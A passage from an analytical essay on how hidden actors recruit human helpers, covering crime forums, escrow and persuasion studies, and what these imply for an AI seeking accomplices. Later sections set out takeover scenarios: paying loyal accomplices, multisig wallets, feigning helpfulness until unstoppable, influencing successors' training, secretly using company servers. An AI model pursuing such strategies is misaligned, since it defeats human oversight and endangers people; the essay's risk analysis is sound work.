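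Customers paid Yura anyway because people act on the chances they believe in. A customer who valued a killing at the same invented $50,000 and put its chance of happening above 20 per cent would send $10,000. Yura's false escrow and his stories about failed attempts sustained such beliefs. Workers can misjudge their chances too, and a teenager who is sure the police won't find him may accept a job that an older criminal would refuse.

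The conditions can apply to unpaid helpers if *W* includes satisfaction as well as money. They are then harder to test, because nobody can measure how much satisfaction Larissa Schiavo got from an evening in Dolores Park.

### Markets that shrink to nothing

*The Market for "Lemons"* (Akerlof, 1970) gives a numerical example of how the used-car market can collapse. Every car is worth 50% more to buyers than to its owner, and all cars sell at one price because buyers can't tell which are good.

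Suppose owners value their cars at anything from nothing to $20,000, spread evenly, and buyers value each car at 50% more than its owner does. At a price of $10,000, only owners who value their cars at less than that will sell. The average car on offer is then worth $7,500 to a buyer, so nobody pays $10,000. If the price drops to $7,500, the owners of the best remaining cars withdraw them, and the average car is worth only $5,625 to a buyer. The same thing happens at every lower price until no cars are for sale. Akerlof concluded that the cost of dishonesty includes the honest trade it prevents as well as the losses of people who are cheated.

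George Akerlof's "The Market for 'Lemons'" lists remedies for buyers' uncertainty about quality, including guarantees, licences and brand names, which let a disappointed customer retaliate by shopping elsewhere. It also observes that lenders in poor countries gave credit only if they could easily enforce repayment or knew the borrower personally. People who help a hidden actor usually can't easily enforce its promises and don't know it personally.

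Criminals had this problem long before the internet. In *Codes of the Underworld*, the sociologist Gambetta explains that they can't freely advertise or ask formal institutions to settle disputes and certify quality. Even finding a genuine partner is difficult. A passage from the book quoted in *Criminal ISO other criminals* points out that a man does little to prove he is a criminal by saying he is ready to deal or wearing dark glasses. An undercover agent could do both. Gambetta treats tattoos and scars as better evidence, much like entries on a résumé, presumably because few people would acquire them just to deceive somebody. An actor without a body has no scars to show, and anyone can type the kind of claims about military careers that appear on murder websites.

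Criminals can also hold each other's secrets. Washington Monthly's *how violence is a source of trust* (2013) introduces research by Paolo Campana and Federico Varese on this. If two men each know of a violent act by the other, either can threaten to reveal it if they fall out. The article compares this to economist Thomas Schelling's remark that the right to be sued is among the most valuable in business. Online, this exchange is often one-sided. A recruit who films himself shooting at a house gives his customer evidence against himself, but may never learn the customer's name.

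### What can stand in for a name

Work that both sides can check needs the least trust. Satoshi could see whether Malmi's installer worked, and Malmi could see whether Satoshi's correction stopped the crashes. But when money is involved, one side still has to go first, because a buyer can inspect a photograph and then refuse to pay for it.

Escrow deals with that problem for a fee. Lusthaus (2025) interviewed almost 250 people in 20 countries for *The Cybercrime Industry*, including police, security professionals and former cybercriminals, and found that escrow providers on criminal forums typically charge 3 to 5 per cent. On a $30,000 sale of stolen card data, a 5 per cent fee is $1,500, so a provider who stole the payment would gain as much as from 20 honest deals of that size. Buyers therefore look for a provider with a long record and more to lose by cheating. One security professional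 told Lusthaus that a theft by such a provider would be as rare as a "nuclear explosion". Drug markets have fared worse, and in one case the administrators disappeared with $12 million.

Repeated dealing gives both sides a reason to be honest. A former malware dealer told Lusthaus that a partner who has completed a few deals is unlikely to vanish after the next one, because he will earn more by carrying on. A newcomer has no record, and may struggle to build one if people deal only with those they know. Some forums therefore require existing members to vouch for new ones, and may make the sponsor repay anyone the newcomer cheats. Building a reputation also means keeping the same name, which gives the police something to follow. Rutgers' *Industry Of Anonymity*, a review of an earlier book by Lusthaus, calls this conflict between staying anonymous and managing a brand a fundamental dilemma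 for cybercriminals.

Silk Road combined escrow with reputation. For *Traveling the Silk Road* (2012), Christin copied the market's public pages almost daily for nearly six months and estimated sales of $1.2 million a month. Buyers had to pay into escrow and review the seller. Only sellers with more than 35 completed sales and over a month on the site could ask for the money before the goods arrived. Of 184,804 reviews, 97.8 per cent were positive, but Christin warns against reading too much into this. A study of eBay also found that over 99 per cent of reviews were positive, and he suspects that most frauds on Silk Road happened in private sales, which left no reviews.

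Early payment seems to have caused little trouble. Of the 20,884 reviews that mentioned it, 342 (1.6 per cent) gave one or two stars out of five, compared with 1.4 per cent of all reviews. This comparison probably understates the problem, because buyers who paid early also left their reviews early and did not always update them. One seller of a very popular drug cut its price by 20 per cent just before a site-wide sale on 20 April, then abruptly left. Users suspected that many prepaid orders never arrived, a fraud that the seller's good reputation had made possible.

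Partners who receive a share of the proceeds have their own reason to do the job well, so they need less supervision. Profit-sharing suits ransomware, where a successful attack produces money to divide, but not a job like holding a sign, which produces none.

These devices work imperfectly even among professionals. Lusthaus examined 160 disputes on Darkode, an invitation-only criminal marketplace that police closed in 2015. Sellers had taken the money and delivered nothing in 35 of them, and buyers had taken the goods without paying in full in 12. Sellers often demanded payment in advance, so buyers carried most of the risk. The median loss was $300. Administrators banned the accused in 12.5 per cent of disputes and made them compensate the victim in 9.4 per cent. Most of the other disputes led to milder penalties or had no clear result.

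Lusthaus still thinks the forums made cooperation easier, and the history supports this. In the 1990s most cybercriminals worked alone or in very small groups. Cooperation grew once forums began to keep a record of what each member had said and done. An FBI agent later became an administrator of DarkMarket, a leading forum, and after the arrests that followed, many experienced criminals withdrew into smaller circles. The internet's rapid growth over the same years must account for some of the early increase in cooperation, but it can't explain the withdrawal.

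### Legal, cheap, checkable and divisible

These cases suggest that a hidden actor gets help most easily when a task is legal, cheap, easy to check and divisible into small parts. A legal task is unlikely to lead to arrest, and a cheap, divisible one lets each side find out whether the other is honest while risking little. Satoshi's requests and most jobs on RentAHuman met all four conditions.

Silk Road's drug sales met all but the first of these conditions. The site banned advertisements for assassinations, so we can't tell from their absence whether its escrow would have made hired killings possible. Escrow and customer reviews can make a trade safer, but they can't supply customers. Silk Road moved weapons sales to a separate site with similar technology, which closed within six months, reportedly for lack of business.

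Ransomware is a harder case because it is illegal and an attack may take weeks of work. But both sides can check the result, and each attack is a separate deal. Even Operation Cronos led to only two arrests, so a LockBit affiliate might reasonably have thought prison unlikely. Most affiliates still left after the police contacted them. Their work had always been illegal, but their estimate of the risk and their trust in LockBit had changed.

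Violence by people recruited through apps fits the rule least well. Filmed proof makes the work easier to check, small first tasks make it easier to divide, and some Swedish recruits were too young to prosecute. But none of this explains why adults such as Patrick McGovern-Allen and Dylan Earl risked long prison sentences. They may have misjudged the danger, or wanted something besides money.

The rule therefore describes how many people will help, but doesn't guarantee that nobody will. If one person in 10,000 would burn down a warehouse for a stranger, almost everyone asked will refuse, but an actor that asks 100,000 people will find about ten who agree, though one of the people it asks may be a police officer.

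These conditions risk explaining too much, because after any surprising crime someone can say the criminal must have thought it worthwhile. They are useful only if they lead to predictions that could turn out wrong, such as that fewer people will help when arrest becomes more likely. LockBit and DarkMarket both fit that prediction, but in both cases the police also damaged the criminals' systems or their trust in one another, so the effect of fear alone is unclear.

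### The personas nobody counted

People have heard of the actors in the table because something came of their efforts or because they failed in an unusually strange way. An anonymous programmer who announced a new currency and got no replies would leave at most a forgotten forum post. Studying only well-known actors such as Satoshi therefore makes success look much more common than it is.

Christin's daily copies of Silk Road recorded 1,239 sellers over the whole period but only 564 on the last day, so someone who looked only then would have missed more than half. Half of all sellers left within about 100 days, and 112 were present throughout. Some of those who disappeared from public view may have done well, because established sellers could hide their pages and deal only with existing customers.

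Undetected successes are also missing from the record, which biases it in the other direction. Jia Tan's backdoor might have been one of them, since Andres Freund found it only by accident. If a murder website ever supplied a real killer, the police may have investigated the death without learning about the order. Failures probably far outnumber such successes, since it is so easy to make a request that nobody answers, but no one has counted either.

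Estimating a base rate of success requires a count of attempts. LockBit's records come close to providing one for affiliates, since they suggest how many never received a ransom. Nobody has a similar figure for operators who advertised a ransomware service and attracted no affiliates. Researchers could use forum archives to find every account that advertised for partners in a given month, follow each for a year, and record how many found a partner or received a payment.

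Companies already hold some of the data on legal work. RentAHuman could publish the outcome of every listing, including who posted it, whether anyone did the job and whether the worker was paid. PawLogic could report how many of its 27,000 agents have ever sold anything to a person outside its platform. Better still, researchers could post the same harmless jobs under a real name, a pseudonym and the name of a declared AI, randomly vary the pay and the use of escrow, and count how many people finish the work. They could not ethically do this for arson or murder, so the base rate for violent crime will have to come from court files and leaked messages, which mostly cover people who were caught.

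## Whether the human precedents understate or overstate what AI could do

Even a complete record of what pseudonymous people have tried could understate or overstate what an AI could do, because an AI has both advantages and disadvantages compared with a person. It can hold far more conversations than a person can, and recent models argue very well. But it has no body to fall back on, and the company that runs it can switch it off. Few writers have directly compared AI systems with pseudonymous people. Some arguments for and against the comparison come from the wider debate about AI takeover, and others are only inferences from the human cases.

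### Thousands of conversations at once

Jia Tan worked on xz for fourteen months before getting the right to change its code, and Satoshi once left his email unread for six weeks. An AI doesn't tire, and it can run many copies of itself at once, which is the core of Karnofsky's argument. Extra conversations matter most when willing helpers are rare. To talk to 100,000 people for 14 minutes each, one person working eight hours a day would need about eight years without a day off. Software that ran 1,000 conversations at once would finish within 24 hours. Both would find about the same number of helpers, but eight years is too long for most schemes.

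Criminals already overcome the limit on how many hours one person can work by using other people's labour. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues, 2025) draws on interviews with 145 insiders from "romance-baiting" scams, in which a stranger befriends the victim by text for weeks and then recommends a fake investment. Crime syndicates run these scams from compounds in Southeast Asia, and many of the workers are victims of human trafficking. In one division of about 300 people in Myanmar, 87 per cent worked on finding victims and gaining their trust. All 34 insiders asked about AI said they used ChatGPT at work, mainly to translate, polish and draft messages. None described a scam that software ran from start to finish, partly because trafficked workers still cost less.

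The researchers also tested how well software could keep up a friendship. Twenty-two volunteers exchanged WhatsApp messages with two partners for seven days, believing that both were human, although one was a language model. On the last day each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. Ten volunteers (46 per cent) did so for the software and four (18 per cent) for the human. The sample is small to generalize from, and the partners recommended different apps, one for productivity and one for puzzles. The human partners were university recruits with six hours of training, and Gressel and colleagues acknowledge that practised swindlers might have done better.

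Copies of one model share its habits, which could make them easier to catch than human swindlers, who each write differently. A model normally replies immediately, in long, faultless paragraphs, and never starts a conversation, so Gressel and colleagues had to write extra software to hide these signs. Some volunteers still had doubts when their partner seemed to know too much. A platform that learned to recognize one copy might therefore be able to remove them all. This is an inference, and tests of current filters give it little support. The three filters the team tried flagged none of the romance-baiting conversations, probably because friendly messages look harmless.

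A company can also stop every copy it runs, which nobody can do to a gang. Some users lost interest in their chatbot personas when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. But the company first has to notice the problem, and it can't stop a stolen copy or a model that anyone can download.

### A contest with professional persuaders

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) provides the best evidence that AI can out-persuade people. It reports four experiments in which 6,923 participants held 18,978 typed conversations. They came from an online survey service and earned about £12 an hour. Nobody told them whether their partner was a person or a language model.

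In the first three experiments, the partner argued for one of ten positions on British policy. Participants rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after, and a control group chatted with an AI about a neutral topic. In the first two experiments, the AIs moved opinion by 13.9 points compared with the control group. The AIs' opponents included world-championship debaters, who had studied the issues in advance and could win £1,000 bonuses. Some debaters later practised against the AI that had beaten them.

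| The AI's opponents | Outcome | The AI's lead |
|---|---|---|
| Championship debaters | Change of opinion | 6.0 points |
| Championship debaters after coaching | Change of opinion | 4.1 points |
| Professional canvassers | Change of opinion | 5.9 points |
| Professional canvassers | Share of £1 donated | 14.7 points |

The AI's advantage seems to come from speed. Its messages averaged 294 words and arrived in under a second, while the debaters' messages averaged 54 words and took 95 seconds. When the researchers held the AI to roughly the debaters' pace and length, it made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and the coached debaters were as persuasive as it was. Participants could barely tell accurate claims from false ones, and both kinds were about equally persuasive.

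In the fourth experiment, which involved real money, Claude Opus 4.6 competed with 18 canvassers from AppcoUK, a firm that had raised money for the charity Save the Children. Of 2,888 participants, 1,528 talked to the AI, 1,019 to a canvasser and 341 to the control AI. Each participant then had a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to the charity. Compared with the control group, the AI raised the average gift by 21.3 pence and the canvassers by 6.6 pence, so the AI was about three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain, because the 95 per cent confidence interval for the canvassers' effect runs from 1.5 to 11.6 pence. The AI's lead over the canvassers is much more certain, at between 11.3 and 18.1 pence.

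### Why a £1 gift is weak evidence about dangerous help

The participants in the donation experiment gave away money they had just received, and it went to a famous charity. In its ordinary work for Save the Children, AppcoUK raised £824,297 of donors' own money from 22,583 people, an average of £36.50 each. The researchers also supplied the AI with an audience and paid people to listen. The AI Village agents had to find their own donors in April 2026 and raised only $510. Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that how many people a persuader reaches may matter more than how persuasive it is.

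The effects also faded. The researchers contacted participants again in September 2026, five to ten months after the political conversations. Among those who replied, the AI's effect on opinion had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. When participants in the donation experiment received another £1 about four and a half months later, neither the AI's effect nor the canvassers' was detectable. An accomplice like Christina Chapman has to keep helping for years. More conversations might renew the effect, but the researchers have not yet tested this.

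Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic by then, called the persuasion of strangers an overrated danger in the July 2025 80,000 Hours interview *Holden Karnofsky on dozens of opportunities to make AI safer*. He argued that a million more scientists would greatly speed up a field of research, but a million more persuasion experts would barely change how people vote. In his view, the studies that find large effects mostly cover subjects people have never thought about and won't act on. The later donation experiment partly addresses this objection because it measured what people did, although giving up part of £1 is very easy.

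He worries much more about AI companions, because someone who already has a relationship with an AI may do what it asks. The users who spent months posting for their personas are a better example of this than of persuasion by clever argument.

A recruit also has time to reconsider a crime. A man asked by an AI to store stolen equipment can look up the likely sentence or ask a friend for advice. Thirty-seven quick claims might make him underestimate the risk, as some teenagers recruited by gangs seem to have done, but the experiments don't show how long he would believe them. On this evidence, the human cases probably understate how well an AI can win small favours in a first conversation. They may be a better guide to help that demands more of the helper or has to last.

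### What would keep an accomplice loyal

The human cases overstate what an AI could do with the same money and skill, because the humans could do some things for themselves that an AI could not. Dmitry Khoroshev, the alleged head of LockBit, remains free in Russia. Satoshi, whoever he was, could presumably act in person, for example to sign a lease. An AI that has left its developer's servers needs someone else to provide the computers it runs on.

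Karnofsky answers that an AI would use allies for these things. In his post on Cold Takes, he also suggests that an AI could make a deal with a government, which might shelter it as Russia has sheltered ransomware gangs. But a government would be more dangerous to the AI as well as a much stronger accomplice, because it could seize the servers it housed.

The prospect of more fees probably kept Chapman honest, but it might not be enough for an accomplice who held something more valuable. Suppose he holds the title to a $500,000 building full of the AI's servers, earns $5,000 a month for looking after it and expects the work to last three years. He would make $180,000 by staying honest and $500,000 by selling the building. The AI would have to pay him nearly $14,000 a month to match that. It would do better to let him hold less at a time, for example by having him rent the space and sending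 him the $10,000 rent each month. He could then steal only one payment before the fees stopped. Chapman was in a similar position, since the workers' wages reached her accounts a little at a time.

An AI could also protect its money with a cryptocurrency wallet that needs two or more keys to approve a payment, so that no single helper could empty it. Hardware is harder to protect, because an accomplice can unplug it and may be able to copy a key from it. The AI could threaten to expose the accomplice's part in a crime, but he could go to the police first and ask for leniency. LockBitSupp allegedly offered to help the police against his competitors.

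Believers might work for nothing, although many users abandoned their personas after an obvious lie. The most practical helper may be a landlord or a server company that thinks it has an ordinary customer. Such a helper doesn't need to be loyal as long as the AI pays its bills on time, but it will probably stop helping when it learns the truth, as Lasse Collin did with Jia Tan. An AI could still keep an accomplice, but these cases suggest that it would need several, each of whom it could do without, and that every additional one who knew the truth could report it.

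### Help that an AI can get without hiding

An AI that a company deploys doesn't need an accomplice to get everyday help. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, expects that powerful AI could give directions to people and order materials through a computer. Luna already does both on a small scale at Andon Market, using a company's name and money.

Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that a hostile AI's best strategy might be to stay helpful and honest while people put it in charge of more and more of their work, until it was too powerful to stop. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that a newer model with different goals might replace the AI before then. Karnofsky agreed that this could give the AI a deadline. It might respond by trying to influence the training of its successors, which would carry some risk of discovery.

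An AI that follows this strategy would be more like a trusted manager who abuses his position than like a pseudonymous stranger. Among the hidden actors, only Jia Tan came close to this, doing good work for two years before planting the backdoor. People who refuse to deal with anonymous strangers may willingly follow instructions from software their employer has approved, so the failures of murder websites and begging agents are no reason to be confident that an AI in that position would fail too.

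The comparison becomes useful again if the AI wants something its company would forbid. Luna's staff have contracts with Andon Labs, and they would have little reason to obey Luna after the company had dismissed it. A dismissed AI would be in no better position than a pseudonymous person. Karnofsky's post on Cold Takes describes how AIs could avoid this by finding security holes in the company's servers and using the machines for their own projects while appearing to work on the company's. They would then need no outside helpers until somebody noticed.

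### Whether checks would grow fast enough

Banks, platforms and police adapted to the human actors, but often slowly. LockBit had been advertising for four years before Operation Cronos. Agents searched Chapman's house three years after she began working for the North Koreans, and American laptop farms were still operating three years after that. The response was much faster when somebody already had the means to act, as when Tether froze tokens 37 minutes after the main Binance theft. Nobody seems to have measured how quickly checks tightened after each case, and these dates partly reflect how long the authorities took to notice a problem.

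AI systems may change faster than institutions do. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments lasted only seven months but used both Claude Opus 4.1 and Claude Opus 4.6. An institutional response that takes four years could arrive long after the system it was meant to stop had been replaced.

People could also adopt some defences quickly if they were frightened enough. Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that companies could defend against cyberattacks by keeping more systems offline, demanding more authentication and making payments harder, somewhat as in 1990. They don't, he said, because it would be "a pain in the neck". The same measures would hinder an AI trying to open an account or rent a server. Hackenburg and colleagues expect platforms to become more secure as AI improves, which could keep a persuasive AI from reaching its intended audience.

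People adapt to a danger only if they see it. Karnofsky pointed out that many business customers use AI under agreements that require every conversation to be deleted, so investigators might blame a person for harm that an AI had caused. If an AI behaved well while it waited to act, they would have nothing to investigate.

Tighter checks can also lead impostors to hire accomplices. When employers began to distrust video, the North Koreans paid Americans to appear on camera and give fingerprints. An AI could do the same, but each check would add someone who had to be paid and might reveal the scheme. Checks will therefore probably limit an AI that has to deceive new people every week, but they would do less against one that needs a few servers once and gets them before anybody is alarmed.

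### From a foothold to a takeover

No actor in these cases had nearly as much help as taking over a country would require. LockBit had 194 affiliates. The highest estimate of North Korea's scheme implies about 11,000 workers, and most of them presumably serve their own government. QAnon had millions of believers, but few did anything specific that Q asked.

Karnofsky replies in a post on Cold Takes that an AI might need only a small start. He argues that a "relatively modest" amount of property, safe from shutdown, could house a huge population of AIs. They would earn money, recruit more allies, develop weapons and set up robot factories, then use the proceeds to expand. The authorities might not understand the threat until the site was strong enough to make them hesitate, as they do before attacking some small countries. The AIs could also hide underground or spread over many sites.

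The modest property and the huge population are hard to reconcile, at least at the beginning. Karnofsky's 300 million copies, at 10^14 operations a second each, need all the computers that trained the model. Suppose an accomplice houses 1,000 AI chips, each of which performs 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a leading chip in the mid-2020s. They could run

1,000 × 10^15 / 10^14 = 10,000 copies

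The 1,000 chips would cost $30 million, at an assumed $30,000 each, and use about as much electricity as 1,000 American homes. Running 300 million copies would take 30 million chips. Karnofsky expects AIs to find more efficient ways to run, and 10,000 skilled researchers who never sleep would be formidable even without those gains. But companies and governments would have far more chips, and AIs of their own. His scenario is most plausible if those AIs join the hostile side, and he told 80,000 Hours that AIs at different companies might have trouble coordinating. He also said that humans would start with most of the resources and the advantage of defending, so the AIs would probably have to win by inventing better technology.

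Michael Vermeer, of the research institute RAND, listed in Scientific American four things an AI would have to do to wipe out humanity. It would have to adopt that aim, gain control of the physical systems to carry it out, persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep itself running after everyone was dead. His team concluded that the attempt would fail without all four. An AI that took over but left people alive would not have to meet the last requirement, because it could keep using human workers. It would then depend on their obedience, as La Boétie's tyrant did.

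In *How Long Until AI Doesn't Need Humans?*, Ajeya Cotra and the journalist Timothy B. Lee disagree about how many human workers an AI would need in a society where it directs people through cameras and earpieces. Cotra thinks a few thousand might be enough if millions of robots did most of the work. Lee thinks it would take tens of millions, because somebody has to be at the mine in Chile, up the telephone pole or in the crawl space when a robot can't finish the job. He also hopes people would not put up with such an arrangement.

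Cotra's few thousand people would be a large criminal organization by the standards of these cases. Ten million people would be more than 50,000 times as many as LockBit's affiliates. Cotra thinks AI will more likely than not be able to do without people within ten years, while Lee gives that less than a 10 per cent chance within 20 years. Both are discussing what it would take to sustain a population of AIs, so neither headcount is an estimate of how many helpers an AI would need to gain a first foothold.

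The early steps could consist of tasks that strangers do readily, such as renting a server or receiving a parcel, which are legal, cheap and easy to check. Building weapons lacks these advantages, but an AI could divide the work among suppliers who each saw only an innocent part. It is hard to judge from the cases whether the project would stay secret, because none of the actors tried to build anything so large.

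A biological attack might need the fewest helpers. Karnofsky listed bioweapons among the AIs' options in 2022, but in the 2025 interview he called them one of the worst strategies an AI could choose. He argued that survivors would be furious, would know what they were facing and could still shut the AI down. He made an exception for a weapon that did far more harm than any past pandemic.
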